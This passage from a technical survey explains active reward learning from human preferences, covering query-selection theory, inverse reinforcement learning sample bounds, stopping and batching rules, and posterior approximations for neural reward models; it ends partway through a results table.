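The savings measured so far vary widely. In one experiment, a learner gained as much from 20 actively chosen mazes as from 100 taken in rotation, while in some other experiments active selection did no better than random selection. When only one number is unknown, we can calculate the saving directly, and it depends mostly on how the expert makes mistakes.

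### Locating one number

Suppose the learner wants to know the penalty θ that the expert assigns to crossing a muddy square, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The learner can choose a value t and ask whether the expert would rather accept a penalty of t than cross the mud. An expert who never errs says yes exactly when θ is greater than t.

A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining interval halves it with each error-free answer, as in the binary search over tasks. Seven such answers leave an interval of 1/128, or about 0.008.

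A passive learner might draw its thresholds at random. With n thresholds it cuts the range into n + 1 pieces and finds out which piece contains θ. A piece of length L contains θ with probability L, so long pieces count for more, and the expected length of the piece that contains θ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i L_i^2\Big]=(n+1)\times\frac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)}=\frac{2}{n+2}$$

Narrowing the interval to an expected width of 0.01 takes 198 random thresholds, or 99 evenly spaced thresholds fixed in advance. Bisection, which chooses each threshold based on the earlier answers, takes 7. The gap widens as the required precision increases. A width of 0.0001 takes 14 questions by bisection and about 20,000 at random.

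Suppose the expert gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however close t is to θ. The learner can no longer rule out any value of θ, but it can put each threshold at the median of its posterior, so that both answers are equally likely. Each answer then provides 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits, the most that any yes-or-no question can provide at this error rate. Narrowing the range from 1 to 0.01 takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so the learner needs at least 13 answers. That is about twice as many as before, but the number still grows only logarithmically with the precision. Random thresholds remain far worse, because only the few that land near θ add new information.

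A Boltzmann-rational expert is a different case, because this expert's errors concentrate where the learner most wants to ask. The probability of a yes is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\theta-t)}}$$

and the Fisher information about θ in one answer is β²p(1 − p). This is highest when t equals θ and the expert is undecided, but even there it is only β²/4. The information from n answers adds up to at most nβ²/4, and the standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least one over the square root of that:

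$$\text{standard error}\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\beta\sqrt n}$$

The information a prior adds at the start matters less as the learner asks more questions. To halve the error, the learner has to ask four times as many questions, however well it chooses them.

The table shows how many answers it takes to reach a standard error of 0.01 if the true penalty is 0.5. The second column is a limit that a learner can only approach, because reaching it would require placing every threshold exactly at θ.

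| β | Every threshold at θ | Random thresholds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 40,800 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 400 | 1,010 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 250 | 10 |

With β = 1, choosing the thresholds saves only 2% of the questions, because the expert says yes between 38% and 62% of the time at every threshold, so all thresholds are about equally uninformative. With a larger β, the learner can bisect until the remaining interval is about 4/β wide, the range over which the expert's probability of saying yes goes from 12% to 88%. After that, the information per answer falls quickly. With β = 10, the first question yields 0.54 bits, but by the time the standard error is 0.01, the best available question yields about 0.002 bits.

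Active selection therefore improves only the constant here, but the constant can be large. If only one available question in a thousand gives any information about the mud, a learner that asks at random needs about a thousand times as many questions as an active learner. An active learner can also choose questions with higher stakes. If it asks about ten muddy squares and ten times the price, the gap between the options is ten times as large, which has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10 and lowers the limit from 40,000 questions to 400. This assumes that people become that much more reliable when the stakes grow, which may not be true.

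This difference between experts explains why published guarantees look inconsistent. Binary search over tasks reaches an accuracy of ε in about log₂(1/ε) tasks because Amin and colleagues assume an expert who never errs. The PAC-EIG bound grows as 1/ε² for small ε because a Boltzmann-rational expert is nearly indifferent to the small mistakes that remain. The transfer bound falls as 1/n, rather than the 1/√n above, because it applies to regret, which is proportional to the square of the error in the weights.

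### Bounds that mostly count something else

Theoretical work also bounds the number of samples that inverse reinforcement learning requires. Most of these samples are observations of the environment, so the bounds don't measure how many questions a person must answer.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for finding a reward whose optimal policy is the expert's. It needs on the order of n² log(nk) samples for n states and k actions. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they prove that some problems require at least about n log n samples, whatever the method.

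The proof uses n decision problems that differ only slightly in their transition probabilities, and a reward that works for one fails for all the others. To find the right reward, the learner has to work out which problem it is in. That takes information proportional to log n, and each observed transition provides at most about 3.4/n nats. With 100 states, a learner that has seen a trajectory of 47 states still fails at least half the time.

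In this setting the learner knows the expert's whole policy from the start and uses all its samples to estimate the transition probabilities. The reward depends only on the state, and the expert's action must be better than every alternative by some margin. Komanduru and Honorio tried five methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, on a simulated problem with seven states and seven actions. All five failed more than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the bound, and they improved only well above it.

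Other researchers aim to recover every reward that fits the expert's behaviour, which is the polytope from the Ng–Russell condition. Metelli and others introduced this aim in 2021. Lindner and others took it up in 2022 for problems with a deadline, with a learner that has to explore an unknown environment and so must reach a state before it can observe anything there. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick any state and time step, try an action, and see both where it leads and what the expert would do. With S states, A actions, H time steps and a failure probability of δ, they prove that the learner needs at least on the order of

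$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

samples to find every reward to within ε. Sampling all states and actions equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Taken at face value, that is a discouraging result for active selection, because in the worst case a cleverer choice of states could save almost nothing.

Metelli and colleagues show that error in the recovered set of rewards comes from errors in the estimated transition probabilities and from mistakes about whether the expert ever takes a given action. How often the expert takes an action doesn't matter, because their expert takes only optimal actions. So if the learner already knows the transition probabilities and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, one answer for each state and time step recovers the whole set exactly.

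With 100 states, 5 actions and 20 time steps, that is 2,000 answers. For the same problem with unknown transitions and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula without its constant gives about 40 billion samples. Nearly all of these samples are used to learn the transitions, which most active reward learners are given in advance. We can therefore infer very little from the bound about how much of a person's time a learner could save.

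Metelli and colleagues also show a risk in narrowing down the candidate rewards. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can make it identifiable, but a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can then reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose the expert's action leads to state X 51% of the time and to state Y otherwise, while the alternative leads to each half the time. The expert evidently prefers X. If the learner estimates 49% instead of 51%, it will conclude that the expert prefers Y. If rewards can also depend on the action, a small change in the estimate changes the set of possible rewards only a little.

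### Choosing one question at a time

In the one-number problem with a constant error rate, asking the best next question is also a good long-term plan. In general, a greedy learner, which picks the question with the highest immediate score, could miss a better sequence of questions. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so a performance guarantee for the greedy learner would be useful.

Bıyık and colleagues offered one in 2019. It rests on submodularity, the formal name for diminishing returns. Let f(A) be the information about the reward from the answers to a set of questions A. The function f is submodular if adding a question q to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

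$$f(A\cup\{q\})-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B\cup\{q\})-f(B)\qquad\text{if } A\subseteq B$$

Mutual information has this property when the answers are independent of one another given the reward.

Suppose the greedy learner has less information than the best set of n questions would provide. Asking all n of those questions would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/n of the gap if asked now, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After m questions, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/n)^m of its original size, which is less than e^(−m/n). With n questions, the greedy learner gets at least 63% of the information the best set would provide, and with n ln(1/ε) questions it gets at least 1 − ε of it, much as in Amin and Singh's guarantee for choosing environments.

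This argument applies to a learner that chooses all its questions before it receives any answers. The learner that Bıyık and colleagues describe updates its posterior after every answer, so the value of a question can rise. In our earlier example with two candidate rewards, odds of 90 to 10 and an expert who errs 10% of the time, a question is worth 0.21 bits. After an answer that favors the less likely reward, asking the same question again is worth 0.53 bits. Averaged over both possible answers, the value falls to 0.12 bits. Submodularity implies only that this average cannot rise.

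*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) uses a stricter condition called adaptive submodularity, which requires that the expected benefit of a question never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are. Information gain does not meet this condition, as the 90–10 example shows, and by 2022 Bıyık had dropped the claim and wrote that mutual information comes with no such guarantee. Volume removal meets the condition, but this helps little because it gives the highest score to questions that teach the learner nothing.

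Greedy information gain may still be a good strategy even though this proof fails. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) cites a 2015 result that it is close to optimal when the answers are independent given the quantity the learner wants to know. This condition holds in the usual model if that quantity is the reward itself, because each answer depends only on the reward and on independent random error.

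It stops holding when the learner wants something coarser, such as which policy is best. Suppose the best route depends only on whether the expert's attitudes to mud and gravel match, and the expert is equally likely to mind or not mind each of them. The learner learns nothing about whether they match by asking about only one of them, but the two answers together determine the best route. A greedy learner that scores questions by their information about the route would give both questions zero and might instead ask a less useful third question that scores slightly higher. This is a drawback of scores that aim at acting well, although they are better at ignoring irrelevant parts of the reward.

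### Cutting the links that matter

Identifying the true reward can take many more questions than finding the best policy. In an example adapted from Golovin and colleagues, 100 candidate rewards are equally likely, and 99 of them lead to the same best policy. Each question asks whether one particular candidate is the true reward, and the expert always answers correctly. Asking about the one candidate with a different best policy is enough to determine which policy is best. But if the learner chooses questions to identify the reward itself, all 100 are equally informative, and it may need about 50 before it stops.

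The EC² algorithm (equivalence class edge cutting) groups the candidate rewards by the decision they lead to and links every pair of candidates in different groups. Each link's weight is the product of the two candidates' prior probabilities. An answer cuts a link when it rules out at least one of the two candidates, and the learner asks the question that is expected to cut the most total weight.

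In the example, 99 links join the odd candidate to the others, with a total weight of 0.0099. Asking about the odd candidate cuts all of them whatever the answer is. Asking about any other candidate would cut 0.0002 on average, so the algorithm makes the right choice by a factor of 50. The weight cut is adaptive submodular, which lets Golovin and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is at most

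$$2\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}+1$$

times the minimum, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any candidate. For 100 equally likely candidates, this factor is about 10.

The learner can handle mistakes by treating each possible pattern of errors as part of the candidate. If the expert will answer exactly one of 20 questions wrongly, each candidate reward becomes 20 candidates, one for each question that might be answered wrongly. All 20 belong to the same group, because the learner doesn't need to know where the error was. This works if any two rewards differ in their answers to at least three questions. It fails if all the answers might be wrong at once, because then no set of answers can rule out any reward for certain. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the 2010 guarantee as covering only error-free answers.

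The obvious extension is to shrink each link in proportion to the likelihood of the answer, but this brings back the flaw of volume removal. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a coin-flip question scores 0.18, higher than the 0.112 for an informative question answered without error. They correct this by subtracting the score a useless question would get, and they prove that this method needs only polylogarithmically more questions than the best plan for a somewhat stricter error target. The proof requires yes-or-no answers whose error rate doesn't depend on which candidate is true. A Boltzmann-rational expert doesn't meet this condition, because the expert's error rate depends on the gap between the options under the true reward.

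### When to stop asking

The stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues ends the session when no question's EIG exceeds its cost. This rule can also fail, because the value of a question can rise. We can test it on the same two candidates, with odds of 90 to 10, a 10% error rate and a cost of 0.25 bits per question.

The best question is worth 0.211 bits, so the rule stops immediately. A different learner could ask once and ask again only if the first answer goes against what it expected. The table compares the possible plans.

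| Plan | Expected information | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask once | 0.211 | 0.250 | −0.039 |
| Always ask twice | 0.331 | 0.500 | −0.169 |
| Ask again only after a contrary answer | 0.307 | 0.295 | +0.012 |

The contrary answer comes 18% of the time and leaves the learner at even odds, where a second question yields 0.531 bits on average. If the learner asks a second question only in that case, the expected information is 0.211 + 0.18 × 0.531 = 0.307 bits. This exceeds the expected penalty for asking, 1.18 × 0.25 = 0.295, so stopping at once is a mistake.

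The proof of the rule goes wrong by treating all later questions as fixed in advance. It writes the information from a series of questions as a sum in which each term depends on the earlier answers, then replaces each term with what that question would be worth if asked first. For questions fixed in advance, this replacement cannot lower the total, because a question is worth less on average after other answers. But in the last plan, the learner asks the second question only when its value has gone up. Bıyık repeats the proof in the 2022 thesis, despite dropping the greedy guarantee there for the same reason.

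The error can make the rule stop too early but never too late, since a question worth more than its cost is always worth asking. It seems fairly harmless. In this example, the rule fails only when a question costs between 0.211 and 0.260 bits. By continuing, the learner can gain at most 0.014 bits at a cost of 0.25, and about 0.07 bits at the lower end of the range. In simulations with 100 random users per environment, Bıyık and colleagues found that the rule stopped close to the best point. They assigned lower costs to comparisons in which one feature differs much more than the rest, since people may find these easier to interpret. A larger practical difficulty is deciding how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth.

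### Asking in batches

When the learner uses each answer to choose the next question, the expert has to wait while it computes, and people who trained the Fetch robot complained about this. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), the learner therefore prepares several questions at once and updates its posterior only when it has all the answers. Several people can also answer a batch at the same time.

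The one-number problem shows how many more questions this takes. With an error-free expert, the best batch of k thresholds divides the remaining interval into k + 1 equal parts. To narrow the interval to a length of 0.01, the learner needs the following numbers of questions.

| Questions per batch | Batches | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

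Batches of ten require nearly three times as many questions, but the expert waits for the learner twice instead of seven times.

These figures depend on spreading the thresholds out. If the learner took the ten questions with the highest individual scores, their thresholds would all be near the middle of the interval, and the answers would together give little more than one bit of information. The learner has to balance how informative each question is against how similar it is to the others.

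One simple method, successive elimination, starts with a pool of high-scoring questions, repeatedly finds the two most similar ones and drops the one with the lower score. Biyik and Anari (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two questions with scores u₁ and u₂ and similarity s, the probability of choosing the pair is, in the simplest version, proportional to

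$$u_1^2\,u_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

Two identical questions have s = 1, so they never appear in the same batch. For larger batches, the formula becomes the determinant of a matrix of scores and similarities, and the learner builds a likely batch one question at a time.

The guarantee for these methods is weak. Bıyık proves that batches of k remove at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best one-at-a-time strategy removes, given k ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With batches of ten and ε = 0.01, that is 46 times as many. The proof relies on each batch containing the best question and assumes that the others contribute nothing. The guarantee is also stated in terms of volume removed, which may have little to do with learning.

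In simulations with error-free users and batches of ten questions, the determinantal method learned fastest in three of four environments and tied with successive elimination in the fourth. Choosing the questions with the highest individual scores generally did worst. The next table shows the average time in seconds to produce one question.

| Environment | One at a time | Successive elimination | Determinantal method |
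|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 | 10.8 |

Batching explains only part of the difference. The one-at-a-time learner designed new trajectories for every question, while the batch learners picked from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance. A learner can use such a pool without batches, as Bıyık and colleagues did when they compared EIG with volume removal.

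For the same number of questions, the one-at-a-time learner did significantly better than successive elimination in a simple linear system with noisy answers, and both beat random questions. The one-at-a-time learner did poorly in the tossing and lunar lander tasks. Bıyık suggests that its search for trajectories may have got stuck or that volume removal may have led it to choose poor questions, so those two results are weak evidence about batches.

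Noise also reduces how much the learner loses by choosing questions in batches. With the Boltzmann-rational expert at β = 10 and a learner whose standard error is already 0.01, ten more answers reduce the error only to 0.0099. The best threshold hardly moves, so the learner loses almost nothing by choosing all ten questions beforehand. According to the model, it could even ask the same question ten times, because each answer contains a new random error. A real person would probably remember the first answer and repeat it, which is a good reason to vary the questions.

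## Approximating the posterior when the reward has many parameters

So far we have assumed that the learner can compute its posterior. With one unknown number this is easy, because the learner can store a probability for each of, say, 100 possible values. With ten unknown weights, the same approach would need 100¹⁰ probabilities. Reward models for language models have far more weights, even if the learner fits only the last layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, each with its own weight.

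The learner therefore has to approximate the posterior with something it can store, either a set of samples or a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. It computes every acquisition function from this approximation, so the approximation affects which questions it asks.

### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible rewards. At each step it proposes a small change, calculates how well the new reward explains the demonstrations, and accepts or rejects the change accordingly. The likelihood depends on Q-values, so the learner has to solve the MDP for every proposal. Successive samples are also similar, so it can take thousands of proposals to get a few effectively independent samples.

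Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the planning by proposing Q-values and working out which rewards they imply:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Computing Q-values from rewards takes planning because each Q-value depends on all the later choices, but recovering a reward from Q-values takes only a subtraction. On the mud grid, suppose the learner proposes a Q-value of 5 for going right from the start and 10 for the best move from the mud. The reward for entering the mud must then be 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4.

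The ValueWalk method computes the likelihood directly from the proposed Q-values and the prior probability from the rewards they imply. It then multiplies by a determinant that corrects for the change of variables, although leaving this out made little difference in practice. The number of Q-values has to match the number of unknown rewards, so if the reward depends only on the state, the learner samples one value per state instead.

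The calculation is also easy to differentiate once a softmax replaces the maximum. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose rewards that are far from the current one but still probable. The table shows how many seconds each method took per effectively independent sample.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
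| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of 13, and switching to Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24.

Sampling speed matters more for active selection than for passive collection, because the learner needs a new posterior after every reply. In their active learning experiments, Bajgar and colleagues rerun the sampler from scratch after each demonstration and keep about 50 samples. Drawing 50 independent samples on the 144-state grid would take nearly three and a half hours with PolicyWalk and 39 seconds with ValueWalk.

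Variational inference is faster still. It fits a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the posterior. On three standard control tasks, a variational method called AVRIL took one to five minutes, while ValueWalk took two to 19 hours. But AVRIL keeps only one best estimate of the Q-values, which makes it overconfident about the rewards. On a nine-square grid with a goal and a dangerous square, its posterior gave the true rewards of both squares extremely low probability. An active learner using such a posterior would stop querying rewards it had estimated wrongly. Bajgar and colleagues tried a variational method for choosing demonstrations and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable to use.

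### The Fisher information of a comparison

Comparisons need no planning. If the reward is linear in features and x is the difference between the feature totals of the two trajectories, the Bradley–Terry probability that the expert prefers the first is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta w^\top x}}$$

This is logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. Let y be 1 if the expert picks the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to the weights is β(y − p)x, and its matrix of second derivatives is −β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Changing the sign gives the Fisher information:

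$$F(x)=\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,xx^\top$$

The Fisher information is β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The factor β²p(1 − p) also appeared in the one-number problem. The new factor, xxᵀ, shows which combination of weights the answer depends on. The Fisher information does not depend on the answer y, so the learner can calculate it before asking, using its current estimate of the weights.

To approximate the posterior, the learner finds the most probable weights and fits a Gaussian around them. This is the Laplace approximation. The Gaussian's precision, which is the inverse of its covariance, is the prior precision plus the information from all the answers so far:

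$$\Lambda=\Sigma_0^{-1}+\sum_i\beta^2\,p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$$

A Gaussian's entropy falls by half a bit each time the determinant of its precision doubles. The EIG of a new question is therefore approximately

$$\text{EIG}(x)\approx\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det(\Lambda+F(x))}{\det\Lambda}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1+\beta^2p(1-p)\,x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x\big)$$

This is the formula we found for ratings under a Gaussian prior, with 1/(β²p(1 − p)) as the noise variance. Choosing questions to maximize the determinant is called D-optimal design.

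The prior precision acts as a regularizer. Without it, the determinant is zero until the learner has asked about as many independent feature differences as there are weights, so a learner with 4,096 weights could not rank its first few thousand questions. The prior precision makes the determinant positive from the start and keeps the learner from treating untested directions as infinitely uncertain. As answers accumulate, their information outweighs the prior in the directions they cover.

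Sun and van der Schaar describe two 2025 methods that apply this rule to language models, using the network's internal representation of each response as features. One, *Reviving The Classics*, finds that D-optimal design on the last layer performs well and is stable. The paper suggests that this works because the representation already has a nearly linear relationship to what people prefer, so the method depends on a good pretrained network.

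### Choosing between mud and gravel

Suppose the learner does not know the weights of mud and gravel, each weight has prior variance 1, and β = 1. The learner has asked for four comparisons between routes that differ by two muddy squares. It knows the penalty for each extra step, so it can adjust the lengths of the routes to make both answers equally likely (p = 0.5). Each answer then adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the precision of the mud's weight, so the precisions are now 5 for mud and 1 for gravel. The determinant of the precision matrix is 5 × 1 = 5.

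The learner's next question can compare routes that differ by three muddy squares or by two gravel squares. The mud question would raise the determinant to (5 + 0.25 × 3²) × 1 = 7.25. The gravel question would raise it to 5 × (1 + 0.25 × 2²) = 10, so the learner should ask about gravel.

The table compares the approximate and exact EIG for a learner whose current distribution over the weights is Gaussian. The second row changes the prior, and the third changes how predictable the answer about gravel is.

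| Situation | Mud, approximate | Mud, exact | Gravel, approximate | Gravel, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.27 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Prior variance of gravel is 0.25 | 0.27 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.14 bits |
| p = 0.9 for the gravel question | 0.27 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.22 bits | 0.24 bits |

In the second row, the learner was already fairly sure about gravel, so it should ask about mud despite its four earlier questions.

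In the third row, the approximation leads to the wrong question. It calculates p from only the best estimate of the weights, which makes the answer about gravel look predictable. But the learner is still unsure of gravel's weight, so this estimate of p could be far off. The exact calculation averages over that uncertainty.

The approximation can also give impossible values. If one weight has variance 9 and the routes differ by four squares of that terrain, the formula gives 2.6 bits for an even comparison, although a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit and the exact EIG is 0.84 bits. The formula is most reliable late in learning, when the posterior is narrow. Drawing samples of the weights and averaging over them is safer early on.

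### Asking only until the order is clear

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D-optimal and G-optimal design waste questions if the aim is only to predict which of two responses people prefer. G-optimal design selects the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. Suppose the learner estimates one gap as 3 ± 2 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5. G-optimal design would select the first pair, even though the learner already knows which of its responses is better and is still unsure about the second pair.

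Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{uncertainty in the gap}-|\text{estimated gap}|$$

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. The rule drops a pair once its order is clear.

The paper illustrates how many answers the greedy rule can save with an example of d pairs whose gaps are unrelated. One gap is a small number ε and all the others are 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, settling a gap of ε takes 1/ε² answers. G-optimal design queries all the pairs almost equally often and needs about d/ε² answers, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, G-optimal design needs about 10,000 answers and the greedy rule about 200.

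This goal counts every misordered pair as equally bad. If two responses differ in reward by 0.01, choosing the worse one loses very little reward, but finding out which is worse takes on the order of 10,000 answers. A learner that only needs a good policy should usually leave such pairs unordered.

Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm. The main term in its bound is close to the least that any method could need, as long as the true gaps are not too large. However, the algorithm needs a warm-up. In their synthetic test, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the warm-up formula would require about six million answers for a 5% failure probability, but they used 75. The proof also requires the learner to repeat all its main questions at the end, because its confidence intervals are not valid for data it chose based on earlier answers.

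### When the learner has to reach what it wants to compare

A robot can't always ask for a comparison of the two most informative trajectories, because it first has to find policies that produce them. Searching for the two policies whose difference in features is most uncertain is computationally intractable even in small MDPs. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) instead choose policies by sampling reward weights. In each round, the learner fits the weights to the answers so far and draws new weights from a Gaussian around that estimate. The Gaussian is wider in directions where the learner has less data, so the sampled weights vary more in those directions and the learner explores them. The learner then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for the sampled weights and asks the expert to compare a trajectory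 from this policy with one from the previous policy.

They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the total regret after T rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\kappa\,d^3\,T}$$

where d is the number of weights, so the average regret per round falls as 1/√T. The constant κ is the largest value that 1/(p(1 − p)) could take. It is about 150 if returns can differ by 5 and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10, because answers that are nearly certain reveal little about the size of the gap. A second version collects trajectories in batches and picks the comparisons by optimal design. It performed about as well as the first with far fewer questions.

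### Designing a question or picking one from a list

Most of the methods above score every question in a pool. With 500 items there are 124,750 pairs, and the learner has to average over its samples to score each one. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) calculate the best question directly. In their model, the user is a point in the same space as the items and prefers items closer to that point. They also assume that people answer least reliably when the two items are nearly identical or both very far from what they want.

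If the learner's posterior is a Gaussian with mean μ, the calculation places the two items at

$$\mu+r\,v\quad\text{and}\quad\mu-r\,v$$

where v is the direction in which the learner is most uncertain. Since the items are equally far from the mean, the learner can't predict the answer. The distance r is moderate, so that the user can answer reliably. With 500 items in ten dimensions, designing the pair takes roughly 12,000 times fewer operations than scoring the whole pool.

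The ideal pair may not exist, though. For example, most points in a language model's feature space don't correspond to any actual text. Replacing each ideal item with the nearest real one can make the question less informative, because the two real items may no longer lie on opposite sides of the mean. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore use the ideal pair as a filter and calculate the EIG only for real pairs that resemble it. In a test that used only one person's preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, scoring 20% or 60% of the pairs gave accuracy comparable to scoring all of them and took much less time.

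### Neural reward models

A neural network can learn the good features that a linear reward must be given, but the Laplace approximation then takes much more memory and computation. Even a small network with two layers of 64 units has roughly 5,000 parameters, so its covariance matrix has about 25 million entries. Researchers have tried several ways to represent the uncertainty with less memory and computation.

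An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. The learner treats these networks as samples from the posterior. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare the clips of simulated robots and video games on which an ensemble's networks disagreed most. Dropout trains a single network but switches off a random share of its units for each prediction, so repeated predictions vary. Last-layer methods fix all the earlier layers and sample only the weights of the last one.

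Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the uncertainty to 200 directions in the space of network parameters. They first train the network on eight labelled comparisons and record how its parameters change. The main directions of change become the columns of a matrix A, and the learner then considers only networks of the form

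$$\theta=\theta_*+Az$$

Here θ* denotes the parameters at the end of this initial training, and z is a list of 200 unknown numbers with a Gaussian prior. The covariance matrix now has only 40,000 entries.

After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean μ and covariance Σ of z. Let p be the predicted probability that the expert prefers the first trajectory, g the gradient of p with respect to z, and v an assumed noise variance. The filter treats p as linear near the current mean and computes

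$$k=\frac{\Sigma g}{g^\top\Sigma g+v},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+k(y-p),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-k\,g^\top\Sigma$$

The mean moves further when the answer is more surprising or the learner is less certain. The filter updates using only the latest answer, whereas the other methods retrain on all the data each time. One weakness is the filter's constant noise variance of 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of an answer is p(1 − p), which rises to 0.25 when both answers are equally likely. The filter therefore gives too much weight to answers to questions where the probabilities are nearly equal.

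### Five methods on simulated robots

Zhou and Biyik compared five methods on 12 tasks, including simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each learner asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, choosing them either by EIG or at random. Simulated experts gave the wrong answer about 5–15% of the time. After each question, the researchers measured how much probability the reward model gave to the answers in a separate test set. The table summarizes each method's whole learning curve, and higher scores mean faster learning.

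| Method | Gain from active over random questions | Lead of the active Kalman filter over the active version of this method |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace Kalman filter | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

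The Kalman filter learned fastest on average, but active selection barely helped it. Even with random questions, it would score about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with active questions, so the method for tracking uncertainty mattered more here than the choice of questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and Biyik say that every method did better with active questions chosen by EIG, but their tests do not support this for dropout or the Kalman filter. Choosing questions by disagreement or by the entropy of the predicted answer gave neither the Kalman filter nor last-layer sampling any advantage over random questions.

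The filter's clearest benefit is speed. With active questions, it took 12 minutes, compared with nearly six hours for the Laplace approximation and 13 hours for last-layer sampling, which learned almost as well. The ensemble took about five times as long as the filter. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training steps to match the filter's computation, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn the preferences.

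The ensemble may have done worse because it was small. In a test with three runs, the filter gave the expert's actual answers a typical probability of 80% with five sampled networks, while the ensemble gave them 60%. With 100 networks each, the filter gave them 77% and the ensemble 73%. But training 100 networks takes a lot of computation, while the filter can draw any number of samples.

They also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The Kalman filter had the lowest calibration error and the second-best Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), behind the active ensemble. These results come from three runs on a single task, so they are weaker evidence than the results on learning speed.

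### 958, 563 and 413 questions

In some applications, the learner doesn't know in advance what its own actions will do. For example, someone tuning a wearable robot can set the timing and force of its assistance, but can only find out how the settings affect the user's effort and comfort by trying them. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* simulates this problem. The learner keeps one model of how settings lead to outcomes and another of how much the user values those outcomes. In each query, the learner tries a new setting and asks whether the user prefers it to the previous one.

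A learner that maximizes the expected information gain about the reward might plan a very informative comparison but fail to produce it because it predicted the outcomes wrongly. To address this, the paper proposes a score called boundary lookahead. The learner first picks a set of settings whose comparison with the current one is still uncertain. For each setting it could try next, it simulates the possible outcomes and answers, updates its models of the reward and the outcomes, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain across the set. It then tries the setting that should leave the least uncertainty. A query can therefore score well by revealing the user's preferences, improving predictions of the outcomes, or both.

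The main test used 30 simulated users who cared about eight outcomes. The table shows how many questions the learner needed to predict at least 90% of new comparisons correctly.

| How the learner chose its queries | Questions needed |
|---|---|
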